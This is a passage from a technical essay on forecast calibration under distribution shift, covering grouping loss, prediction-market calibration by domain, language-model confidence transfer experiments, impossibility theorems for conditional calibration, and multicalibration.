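A lower bound near zero might only mean that the tree didn't find the right regions. The size of the grouping loss depends on what X includes. If X is the entire image, it usually determines the correct label, so η, the chance that the network's guess is right, is close to 0 or 1. Nearly all of a recalibrated network's Brier score is then grouping loss. The estimates are better read as the part of the grouping loss that a fairly simple split of the network's own representation can detect.

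### Why recalibrating the forecasts doesn't help

Correcting a forecaster's numbers can fix its calibration loss on P, but it can't separate two questions that received the same forecast. For example, if events rated at 80% happen 70% of the time, the correction replaces every 80% forecast with 70%. Any such correction has the form g(f(x)), so if the forecaster gave both A and B 0.7, no choice of g can give 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B. This constant forecaster is already perfectly calibrated on P, so there is nothing to correct.

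Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration changes the grouping loss from GL to

GL + E[Var(c | g(f))],

where c is again the share that come true at the original forecast. The added term can't be negative, so recalibration never reduces grouping loss. It leaves it unchanged if g is perfect or reversible, and increases it if g merges forecasts that come true at different rates. If g keeps the level sets apart, the covariance formula also gives the same change in each one between P and Q as before.

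Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same pattern in older language models. They asked Mistral-7B who composed various pieces of music and how confident it was in each answer. Isotonic recalibration cut its calibration loss from 0.947 to 0.0004, on a scale that runs up to 2, but the estimated grouping loss only fell from 0.096 to 0.091. With LLaMA-7B and a different measure of confidence, the estimated grouping loss on the same task rose from 0.047 to 0.088. Merging may explain some of that rise, but the estimate is a lower bound and can also change for other reasons. When they fitted a separate curve to each of eight groups of questions, Mistral's estimated grouping loss fell to 0.009.

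*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, someone who sees only the forecast still does best to recalibrate it and act if the result passes a threshold set by how bad each kind of error is. The paper also compares nine ways of adjusting six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Isotonic regression, one of the simplest recalibration methods, improved decisions at least as much as any of the more elaborate ones. Methods that also used the text, such as retraining the model's last layer, did better. The estimated harm to decisions from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in that extra gain, while standard measures of calibration error explained a tenth or less.

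The reweighting by w described earlier does use the features, but it too leaves A and B under one number.

Experiments with large shifts suggest how little ordinary recalibration may achieve. Dong and colleagues trained image classifiers to be calibrated on a source and then measured their calibration error on a target. The error went from 1.5% to 16.2% when a digit reader moved to a new set of digits, from 3.8% to 22.3% when a network trained on art, cartoons and sketches moved to photographs, and from 1.5% to 55.8% when one trained on ImageNet moved to sketches. (Photographs and sketches hardly overlap, so the covariance formula can't account for all of this.)

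In another test, a small network trained on handwritten digits had a calibration error of 61.9% on photographed house numbers. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that adjusts one number to make all forecasts more or less confident, reduced the error to 61.3%. Training for calibration with the correct labels for the house numbers reduced it to 1.0%, but unresolvable questions have no such labels.

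## Do real forecasters hide different error rates behind one probability?

Prediction markets hide different error rates behind one probability. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so they commonly read a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Le estimates that on Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened 88.6% of the time, and weather events at the same price happened 69.1% of the time.

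Language models show a similar pattern when researchers test their stated confidence on one set of questions and then on another, but these tests are harder to interpret.

### The same price in politics and weather

Suppose that 30% of the questions priced at 75 cents are political and 70% are about the weather. The share that comes true is

0.3 × 0.886 + 0.7 × 0.691 = 0.75,

so the price looks perfectly calibrated. If the proportions are the other way round, the share is

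0.7 × 0.886 + 0.3 × 0.691 = 0.83.

In both cases the price is about 14 points too low for politics and 6 points too high for weather. These errors happen to cancel in the first mix, so someone who checked the record on that mix would find nothing wrong, although the grouping loss at this price is 0.008.

Sports made up about three quarters of the contracts traded on Kalshi, so the exchange's pooled record mostly reflects sports. Sports prices were very well calibrated, with an error of 0.008, while the error in politics was 0.117. The mix of scored questions also differs slightly from the mix of questions asked, because 94.1% of Kalshi's closed political markets resolved to a definite yes or no, compared with 99.5% of its weather markets.

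(The price of 75 cents is a bad one for weather. Over all prices, the calibration error for weather was only 0.016. In politics, the gap at 75 cents is much closer to the average gap.)

To compare whole ranges of prices, Le fitted a curve to the trades in each domain at each horizon, meaning the time left until the contract closed:

log-odds of a yes = a + b × log-odds of the price.

The odds of a price p are p/(1 − p), so 75 cents is odds of 3 to 1. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. If a = 0, the true odds are the odds of the price raised to the power b. A slope b above 1 therefore means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For example, a 70-cent contract stands for a probability of about 83% at a slope of 1.83, which is the slope for politics two to seven days before closing. At a slope of 0.69, which is the slope for weather in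 the last hour, it stands for about 64%. (These two figures ignore a, which isn't always close to zero.)

The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi, along with the estimated share of events that happened at 75 cents.

| Domain | Slope, last hour | Slope, 1–2 days | Slope, 2–7 days | Slope, over a month | Share true at 75 cents, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 88.6% |
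| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 77.6% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 77.2% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 74.6% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 73.8% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 69.1% |

In four of the six domains, 75 cents was within three points of the truth, so moving among those four would do little harm at that price. But the domain isn't the only feature that matters. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last week and much too close to 50% more than a month out. Trade size mattered in politics, where the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. (On Polymarket the evidence for a size effect is weak.)

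Checking calibration within one domain and horizon can still miss large differences between kinds of question, because a slope near 1 can come from averaging over them. One to three hours before closing, political contracts had a slope of 0.93, which looks like good calibration. Le found that contracts about the Trump administration made up 63% of those trades and had a slope of 1.08. Contracts about the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, and a small group about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that events with higher prices happened less often. Le suspects that the Biden administration markets were thin and stale.

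The slopes are less precise than you would expect from 353 million trades, because many trades concern the same event and their outcomes aren't independent. The political trades on Kalshi, for example, cover only about 850 events. After correcting for this, Le finds that about half of the raw variation in slopes across domains, horizons and trade sizes is estimation noise, so I wouldn't read much into a difference like the one between 1.07 and 1.20 in the table. Even with this correction, political slopes are reliably higher than average and weather slopes reliably lower, while sports, crypto and finance are hard to tell apart.

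The pattern in politics also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45, compared with 1.61 on Kalshi over the same horizons. But more than a month before closing, the slope was 1.08 on Polymarket and 1.73 on Kalshi. A correction learned from political prices on one exchange might therefore work badly on the other.

Le suggests correcting a price with the a and b for its own domain, horizon and trade size. Unlike a single recalibration curve, this can give different probabilities to two questions with the same price, but it needs past data on the same kind of question. When Le left out one combination of domain, horizon and trade size at a time, the statistical model predicted the missing slopes fairly well, explaining about 72% of their variation. It did poorly when Le left out an entire domain, so someone who had studied five of the domains would not have known how to correct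 prices in the sixth.

### Language models' confidence in their own answers

Tests of language models usually have the model answer a question and give a probability that its answer is right. The outcome Y is whether the answer is right. Researchers train or recalibrate the model on one set of questions and measure its calibration error on another.

Changing the question set can change η as well as the mix. Two questions may look equally hard by every feature anyone recorded, while the model is much more likely to get one of them right. The grading may also differ, for example if a program checks mathematical answers and another language model judges factual ones. So if calibration gets worse on a new question set, we can't tell from that alone how much of the damage comes from covariate shift. (Audits that try to separate the causes come later.)

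**Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere.** *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems. The model gives one probability before it reasons and another after it answers. The training target for the first is the share of several attempts at the problem that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer was right.

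They then tested the second probability on new mathematics problems and on three other question sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions, of which these models got about 5% right). The table gives calibration errors for their method and for two variants they trained for comparison.

| Model | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
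|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 7B, the two targets swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| 30B, confidence before answering only | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |

In one case, the 30B CALIBER model was about as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics even though its accuracy fell from 82% to 58%, so it must have lowered its confidence by about the right amount. In the other cases, the CALIBER models' calibration error was roughly 3 to 18 times as large as on mathematics. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to choose which stage of training to report and to measure the results.

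The model in the last row of the table is almost a constant forecaster. On mathematics, it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 82.8% on mathematics and 61.4%, 62.1% and 4.9% on the other three question sets. If it had given 80.5% to every answer, its calibration errors would have been 0.023, 0.191, 0.184 and 0.756, all within 0.001 of the reported errors. Its calibration looked excellent on mathematics because it had learned roughly how often it was right there, and was poor on the other sets because it was right less often.

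The two 7B models show the same pattern less starkly. The version with swapped targets was slightly better calibrated on mathematics but worse on the other three question sets, so choosing between the two by calibration on mathematics would have selected the worse one for those sets.

The constant-like model used a simplified version of CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before answering. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the full method in *Confidence Before Answering*, rewarding the stated confidence and the answer separately during training. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on mathematics, and a separate copy of the largest on programming problems. The calibration errors below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, two programming benchmarks and two factual ones.

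| Model and training data | Mathematics | Programming | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 7B, mathematics | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 7B, programming | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 7B, probe trained on mathematics | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The smallest model was no worse calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. Its calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.11 on each of the eight benchmarks, although it got 37% of the mathematics, 47% of the programming and 19% of the factual questions right. An error of 0.09 isn't especially good, but the larger models did no better on mathematics and worse elsewhere, so size alone doesn't seem to help. The 7B model's error on factual questions was much larger after training on mathematics than after training on programming, and I don't know of a good explanation.

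Even the poor transfers often reduced error. The 7B model's error on factual questions was 0.58 before any of this training, so the 0.26 in the table is less than half that.

The last row is for a probe, a small separate network that Li and colleagues trained to predict from the language model's internal activations whether the model would answer correctly. On mathematics, the probe's calibration was about as good as CoCA's. On programming, where the model got 77% of the problems right, the probe's error was 0.71. An error that large is possible only if the probe gave very low probabilities to many correct answers.

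It is especially hard to tell a changed mix from a changed link when the new questions are similar to the old ones but use larger numbers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K and a version of it with much larger numbers called GSMHard. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the GSM8K problems right and 35% of the GSMHard problems.

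As the model's confidence, they took the average probability that it had assigned to the words and digits of its final answer. They fitted an isotonic recalibration curve on one set and applied it unchanged to the other. These are the resulting calibration errors:

| Curve fitted on | Error on GSM8K | Error on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.413 |
| GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.064 |

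Recalibration curves failed to transfer in either direction between GSM8K and GSMHard, leaving errors around six times as large as those from a curve fitted on the target dataset. Ma and colleagues call the transfer asymmetric because the curve from GSM8K reduced the error on GSMHard, while the curve from GSMHard increased the error on GSM8K. This is true relative to no recalibration, but the two datasets had very different errors before recalibration.

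This happened because the raw confidence was close to 1 on both sets, so each curve mostly reflected how often very confident answers were right, and that rate was very different for the two sets. The results for Qwen3-4B were similar. Its errors were 0.019 on GSM8K and 0.077 on GSMHard with each set's own curve, and 0.304 and 0.264 with the curves exchanged. Temperature scaling did transfer in one case. When fitted on GSMHard, it gave Qwen an error of 0.051 on GSM8K, close to the 0.044 from fitting it on GSM8K itself.

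Whether this was covariate shift depends on what X includes. If X records the wording of a problem but not the size of its numbers, then the two sets have nearly the same features and the link has changed, because the model is now much less likely to answer the same kind of problem correctly. If X includes the numbers, the link may well be the same, and large numbers have become more or less common. But then the two sets may overlap little, and a curve fitted on small numbers contains no information about large ones. We can't tell from the experiment which description is right, and a user of the recalibrated model would be equally misled under both.

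*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested probes on five open models and nine question sets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. The first probe learned to predict whether a model's answer was right, using the model's activations after it had answered. The second learned to match the first probe's probabilities using only activations from before the answer, with the aim of getting a good estimate of confidence without generating an answer.

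With 500 training examples, the second kind of probe had an average calibration error of 0.19 on new questions from the same question set. An ordinary probe, trained to predict right and wrong answers directly from the same early activations, had an error of 0.23. On a different question set from the same domain, the errors were 0.27 and 0.31. Kale describes this as successful transfer, and the second kind of probe did keep its advantage for all five models, but its calibration transferred less well, with the error growing by almost half.

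Those errors are also large for this data. Kale balanced the question sets so that right answers made up between 35% and 65% of each. Giving every question a probability of 50% would therefore have produced a calibration error of at most 0.15. That forecast could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration error would have been lower than the transferred probes' average.

In transfer between domains, for example from factual recall to mathematics, even the advantage over the ordinary probe appeared only for some amounts of training data, with no stable trend. Kale reports this as a negative result and claims transfer only within a domain.

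### A comparison in regression

Unlike these experiments, the 2023 paper by Liu, Cai and Li directly compares a forecaster that is calibrated on average with one that is calibrated given the features. The comparison concerns regression, where a model predicts a number and estimates how far off it might be.

Liu and colleagues use a finished regression model's errors on past cases to estimate how large its error is likely to be on a new case with similar features. The margin of error can therefore differ between kinds of cases, instead of being right only on average. They found that this simple method did well against existing ones, many of which aim at calibration on average, and that it had an advantage under covariate shift. The method needs enough past cases that resemble the new one, and these quickly become scarce as the number of features grows.

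## Can a forecaster be shown to be calibrated given the features?

If X records only a question's topic, we can check conditional calibration by counting. In the first invented example, 80 of the 800 bill questions in P came true, so a forecaster that gives 10% is right about bill questions, up to sampling error. If X records the full wording and all the evidence on file, nearly every question occurs only once, and a single yes is compatible with any η above 0. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, similarly note that a training set of photographs is unlikely to contain two identical images.

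Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to every question in two worlds, and no question repeats in either. In the first world, η is 0.7 everywhere, so the forecaster is conditionally calibrated. In the second, each question's features determine its answer, and the answers are 70% yes and 30% no, with no pattern. There the forecaster is off by 0.3 on the yes questions and by 0.7 on the no questions, an average error of 0.42. But 1,000 resolved questions would look the same in both worlds, with about 700 yes answers and no pattern. Even a million such questions wouldn't distinguish the two worlds.

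### What the impossibility results rule out

Zhao, Ma and Ermon turn this into a theorem about tests of conditional calibration, which they call individual calibration. If a forecaster sometimes passes such a test, and no single feature value makes up a positive share of the population, then there is another possible world in which the same forecaster is badly wrong at almost every feature value and passes at least as often. So no training method can guarantee a conditionally calibrated forecaster, because the guarantee would itself amount to a test. A forecaster may still be conditionally calibrated, but no one can certify this from data without further assumptions.

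Their theorem is about forecasts of numbers, and Liu and colleagues object that its proof relies on worlds with discrete outcomes, where its measure of calibration isn't meaningful. This objection is fair for regression, but it doesn't help with yes/no questions, whose outcomes are always discrete. The two worlds above also don't depend on that measure.

Zhao and colleagues avoid their own result by letting the forecaster randomise. For example, it could draw its median at random so that the outcome falls below it half the time at every feature value. This is a weaker property, since it disappears if we average the random forecasts, and some useless forecasters have it. Training for it can still be worthwhile. In a simulation where customers sought out a bank's mistakes about credit risk, the bank lost less when its forecaster was trained this way.

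Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies methods that give an interval for η(x) instead of an exact value, which sounds much easier. The interval has to contain η(x) for 95% of new questions on average, whatever the population. Barber proves that any such interval must also contain the answer itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time, again provided that no feature value has a positive share.

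The proof uses the same idea as the two worlds. We draw a very long list of questions and answers from P and treat it as a population of its own. All its questions are different, so within the list η equals each question's answer. A modest sample from the list is practically indistinguishable from a sample from P, so the method must produce the same kind of intervals for both. The intervals have to contain the answers on the list, so they must also contain the answers on P.

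These intervals are very wide. If η is 0.5 everywhere, a 95% interval must have an average length of at least 0.95. A method that ignores the data matches this minimum by giving the whole range from 0 to 1 on 95% of occasions and an empty interval otherwise. The minimum is 0.75 if η is 0.1 everywhere and 0.1 if η is 0.01 everywhere, and more data doesn't lower any of these figures. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) finds the same for medians, which are as hard to bound as the outcomes themselves. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists such results among the field's fundamental limits.

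Barber's theorem doesn't rule out narrow intervals if we assume something about the population. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar questions have similar η. We can then estimate η(x) from the nearest resolved questions, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)) for n questions and d numerical features. Halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times as much with two features and 4,096 times as much with ten. Liu and colleagues prove the same rate for quantiles and show that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that learning can be arbitrarily slow without smoothness. Smoothness is a questionable assumption for questions in ordinary language, because inserting "not" changes η to 1 − η.

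A third result concerns groups of cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the ranges must be right 95% of the time at every feature value, whatever the population, they must be infinitely long on average. Even if we require 95% only within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, a method can do essentially no better than give everyone a 99.5% range.

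The figure is 99.5% because the subgroup can be chosen afterwards. Suppose the features determine each patient's outcome and the ranges miss 1% of patients. Those patients and another 9% form a subgroup of the required size, in which the ranges miss one patient in ten. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every such subgroup, the ranges can miss no more than 0.5% of patients overall.

Guarantees become possible again if someone fixes the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues give a method that works for any chosen collection of groups, and prove that its ranges are reasonably narrow if the collection is simple enough for the amount of data. (Multicalibration, the subject of the next section, makes a similar compromise for probabilities.)

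### When the features settle the answer

Even with unlimited data, conditional calibration on very detailed features may be unreasonable to ask for. The wording of the question "Is 1,000,003 prime?" settles the answer, which is yes, so η is 1 and a conditionally calibrated forecaster must give 100%. Someone without a computer might know that about 18% of numbers of this size ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, and give 18%. That forecast is sensible and would be well calibrated over all such numbers, but if X is the full wording, it is wrong for every one of them, because η is always 0 or 1.

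The same happens with any question if X is detailed enough. A complete description of the world on the day of a vote determines whether the minister had read the report. Every η is then 0 or 1, so a forecaster is conditionally calibrated only if it assigns probability 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no.

In an example from *Calibeating*, it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. A forecaster that gives a 50% chance of rain every day is conditionally calibrated if X contains no features, but not if X includes the date.

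Conditional calibration is therefore useful only relative to some coarser description of the question. Call the description Z. It might contain the topic, the time horizon and a few facts about the evidence. The proof that calibration survives a change of mix required the forecast to depend only on the listed features, and a forecaster that reads the whole question will break this rule. We can repair the proof by adding the forecast itself to the description, and requiring

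E_P[Y | Z, f(X)] = f(X).

The forecaster must be calibrated separately within each value of Z. The proof then works as before if Q has the same share of yes answers as P at each combination of description and forecast.

Choosing Z is a version of the reference class problem in philosophy. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that we can classify an event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for defining probabilities as frequencies. Hájek argues that it also arises if we define them as degrees of belief, as physical tendencies or by logic. So we can't avoid it by calling a forecaster's 70% a degree of belief.

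*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* gives a more optimistic view of forecasters that make many predictions at once. It argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across all the predictions together, though they can't solve it for an individual case. This would help someone who keeps a track record more than someone assessing a single policy counterfactual.

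### One question at three levels of detail

To justify trusting a forecaster on unresolvable questions, a description has to meet two requirements. P must contain enough questions that fit it, and the share of fitting questions whose answer is yes must be the same in P and Q. A more detailed description tends to make the second requirement easier to meet and the first harder, because fewer questions fit it.

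Suppose someone asks whether the transport minister had read a health department report before a vote, and nobody will ever find out. Of the 200 knowledge questions that resolved, suppose 150 were about a report from the minister's own department and 50 were about another department's report. The answer was yes for 105 of the first group and 15 of the second. In Q, three quarters of the knowledge questions are about another department's report. Suppose also that, for each kind of report, the share of yes answers is the same in P and Q.

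| Description of the question | Matching questions in P | Share of yes in P (standard error) | Share of yes in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledge question | 200 | 60% (3.5 points) | 40% |
| The same, about another department's report | 50 | 30% (6.5 points) | 30% |
| The full wording and everything on file | 0 | none | unknown |

The first description is the easiest to check, but it gives the wrong answer. A forecaster that gives 60% to every knowledge question has an accurate record on P, but only 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% of those questions come true in Q. The rate at which questions come true given the first description therefore differs between P and Q. Under the second description only the mix of questions changes, but checking at that level of detail makes the standard error almost twice as large.

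The third description includes everything that anyone recorded, so it is the least likely to miss a difference between P and Q. But no resolved question fits it, and even much shorter descriptions leave too little data. Five yes/no features divide the 200 questions into 32 groups of about six, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points, and ten features create more groups than there are questions.

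Barber's paper puts a similar trade-off into a formula. With M groups and n resolved questions, a method can produce intervals for η whose average length exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most

√(2Δ/α) + c √(M log n / (αn)),

where α is the permitted failure rate and c is a constant. Δ, which Barber calls the blur, is the average distance between η(x) and the share of yes answers in the group that x belongs to. Treating all knowledge questions as one group gives a blur of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15, if the second description captures all the variation in η. Splitting the groups reduces the first term and increases the second. This formula assumes that new questions come from P, so it doesn't include the further cost of a changed mix.

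Researchers in causal inference face the same choice when they compare treated and untreated people. They need the two groups to be comparable given the recorded features, and they need people from both groups at every feature value. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that recording more features makes the first condition more plausible but the second harder to satisfy. In forecasting, the two groups are resolvable and unresolvable questions. The first condition then implies that resolvable and unresolvable questions with the same features have the same η, and the second is overlap.

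They show that overlap is a much stronger condition than it looks when there are many features. Mix equal numbers of questions from P and Q, and suppose that, whatever its features, a question has at least a 10% chance of having come from either population. The density ratio w then lies between 1/9 and 9. This has two consequences:

- No classifier, however clever, can tell from the features which population a question came from more than 90% of the time.
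- If there are p uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, their averages in P and Q can differ by at most 2.67/√p on average over the features. That is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000.

So if each added feature contains even a little new information about whether a question is resolvable, overlap of this kind eventually fails. The full text of a question has many features, and phrases such as "would have" may reveal on their own whether it is resolvable. The classifiers that Afrin and Shihab trained on wording separated most pairs of tasks perfectly.

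D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case in which overlap in a short summary of the features is enough for overlap in all of them. The summary must contain everything relevant to whether a question is resolvable. Even a ten-thousandth detail doesn't reduce overlap if it is equally common in P and Q among questions with the same summary. Whether such a summary exists depends on why some questions resolve and others don't, which a later section discusses.

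Adding features doesn't always make an unchanged link more plausible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes a known exception to the general rule. The rule fails in the earlier example with rumours, where the link was the same given the type alone but changed once X included the rumours.

### Dawid's theorem

We can also discuss calibration on chosen groups of questions without mentioning η. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who is a coherent Bayesian, meaning that their probabilities for everything that might happen obey the laws of probability and that they update them on whatever they learn. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for tomorrow, and the next day they see whether it rained.

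Someone else now picks a set of days on which to test the forecaster. They can use any rule they like, such as Tuesdays, days after rain or days with a forecast near 30%, as long as they decide whether to include a day before anyone knows its weather. After k days, let ν_k be the number of days they have picked, p_k the share of those days on which it rained, and π_k the average forecast for them. Dawid proves that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the following statement:

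if ν_k grows without limit, then p_k − π_k → 0.

Given everything the forecaster knows when making a forecast, they expect the gap between outcome and forecast to be zero on average. The rule for choosing days uses only that knowledge, so the expected gap on the chosen days is still zero. In the forecaster's view the gaps are also uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average gap over the first 1,000 chosen days therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, which shrinks towards zero as the number of chosen days grows. If the rule could use the outcomes, someone could pick only the dry days, and the average gap would no longer have to approach zero.

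This is close to conditional calibration, which requires a forecaster to be right on average over every set defined by the features. Picking only Tuesdays changes the mix of questions, and a coherent forecaster expects to stay calibrated under any such change that uses only information available in advance. The theorem requires calibration only relative to what the forecaster knew at the time.

But the forecaster assigns that probability of 1. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and fully expects to be calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

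In a less extreme example from Dawid, a forecaster believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others. After r rainy days out of n, the forecaster gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain the next day. Suppose it actually rains on 70% of days after a rainy day and 30% of days after a dry one. Half of all days are then rainy, the forecasts settle near 50%, and the ordinary calibration record looks excellent. But on days after rain, the forecast is 20 points too low, and the forecaster had assigned probability zero to this outcome. Dawid shows that the forecaster's expectation of being calibrated almost certainly comes true if the real process is among those the forecaster considers possible and the data are enough to identify it. These are assumptions about the world, and coherence doesn't guarantee them.

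Dawid regarded the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must rule this out in advance and can't recalibrate, however bad the record becomes. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system and replace them if they fail, though he admitted that this is incoherent. Kadane was less troubled, replying that nobody could write down probabilities for all future evidence and that no finite record can contradict a statement about an infinite one.

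Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior beliefs are calibrated whatever happens, a question Dawid had left open. The simplest counterexample is a world where it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), proves the stronger result that every forecasting method fails on infinite sequences of weather that are "typical" in a technical sense from topology. Belot concludes that it is odd for rationality to require certainty of success at something where failure is typical. This argument depends on whether that sense of "typical" matters, and there is some reason to doubt that it does, because by the same standard the long-run share of snowy days typically never settles on a value.

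Dawid's forecaster learns every outcome, which is the more important limitation for unresolvable questions. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards the events as exchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also regard them as independent. Events are exchangeable if the forecaster's beliefs about them don't depend on their order.

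A forecaster is unlikely to be shown to be calibrated on questions with a common cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that ministers always read such reports and a 40% chance that they never do. They should give 60% to each question about whether a minister knew. The first answer would move all later forecasts to 100% or 0%, but if no answer arrives, the forecaster keeps saying 60% while knowing that the answer is yes to all of the questions or to none.

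## How much protection does calibration within many groups give?

We can check whether a forecaster is right on average within many groups chosen in advance, even though we can't show that it is right at every value of detailed features. Multicalibration requires the forecaster to be calibrated within every one of these groups. This is stronger than marginal calibration, and training can achieve it with a realistic amount of data.

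*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced calibration within many groups to prevent a kind of discrimination. A lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. Like the constant forecaster in the two-type example, the lender could be perfectly calibrated over the community and still refuse loans to its creditworthy members. Calibration on every possible subgroup would protect them, but it can't be learned from a small sample. The paper therefore requires calibration only on groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the recorded data, such as a combination of four attributes. There can be a great many of these groups, and they can overlap.

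### Groups as weighting functions

We can describe a group by a weighting function h that gives weight 1 to its members and 0 to all other questions. Other weighting functions take intermediate values, for example by giving more weight to questions with longer horizons. Let H be a collection of weighting functions. A forecaster is multicalibrated on P with respect to H if

E_P[h(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X)=v] = 0

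for every h in H and every forecast v. This means that its errors still average zero in each level set after h has reweighted the questions.

The strength of this condition depends on H. If H contains only the constant function h = 1, the condition is marginal calibration. If H contains every function of the features, the condition is conditional calibration, because we can choose h = η − f, and then the average of (η − f)² must be zero.

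Real forecasters need some tolerance for error. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, let h depend on the forecast as well as the features and require

|E_P[h(X, f(X))(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α

for every h in H, where α is the tolerance. One such h might pick out political questions with forecasts between 70% and 80%.

### Audit, correct, repeat

The usual way to get a multicalibrated forecaster is to start with any forecaster and repair it:

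1. Audit: for each h in H, compute the average of h × (Y − f) over the resolved questions, and find the h for which this is furthest from zero.
2. Correct: add a multiple of that h to the forecast. The best multiple is E[h(Y − f)] / E[h²], which for a group is just the forecaster's average error in it.
3. Repeat the audit with the new forecasts.
4. Stop when no average is further from zero than α.

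In the two-type example (η = 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, equally common in P), the forecaster starts at 0.7 for both types. Let H contain the two types and let α = 0.01. The first audit gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. We break the tie in favour of A and raise its forecast by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, to 0.9. The second audit gives 0 for A and −0.1 for B, so we lower B's forecast to 0.5. In the third audit both values are 0, so the procedure stops with the separating forecaster. Ordinary recalibration couldn't have produced this forecaster because it doesn't use the type.

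When groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops. It does, because each correction lowers the Brier score on P by

E[h(Y − f)]² / E[h²],

which is more than α² if h is never larger than 1 in size. In the example the score fell from 0.21 to 0.19 and then to 0.17. It can't fall below the irreducible 0.17, so even an unlucky choice of groups would have allowed at most 0.04/0.01² = 400 corrections. Deng and colleagues prove the general version, in which the number of corrections is at most of order 1/α².

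If H is too large to check one function at a time, the auditor can fit a regression or a decision tree to the forecaster's errors and use the fitted function as h. *Multicalibration Boosting* describes a version that fits h on one part of the data and measures the violation on another, to make overfitting less likely.

### Why the calibration carries over

Suppose that the link is the same in P and Q, that overlap holds, and that the density ratio w is one of the functions in H. Then we can take h = w in the definition:

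E_Q[Y | f(X)=v] − v = E_P[w(Y − v) | f(X)=v] / E_P[w | f(X)=v] = 0.

The first step reweights as before, and the second applies multicalibration, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated on Q. The proof uses no answers from Q and doesn't require knowing which function in H is the density ratio. The same forecaster is therefore marginally calibrated on every target whose density ratio is in H.

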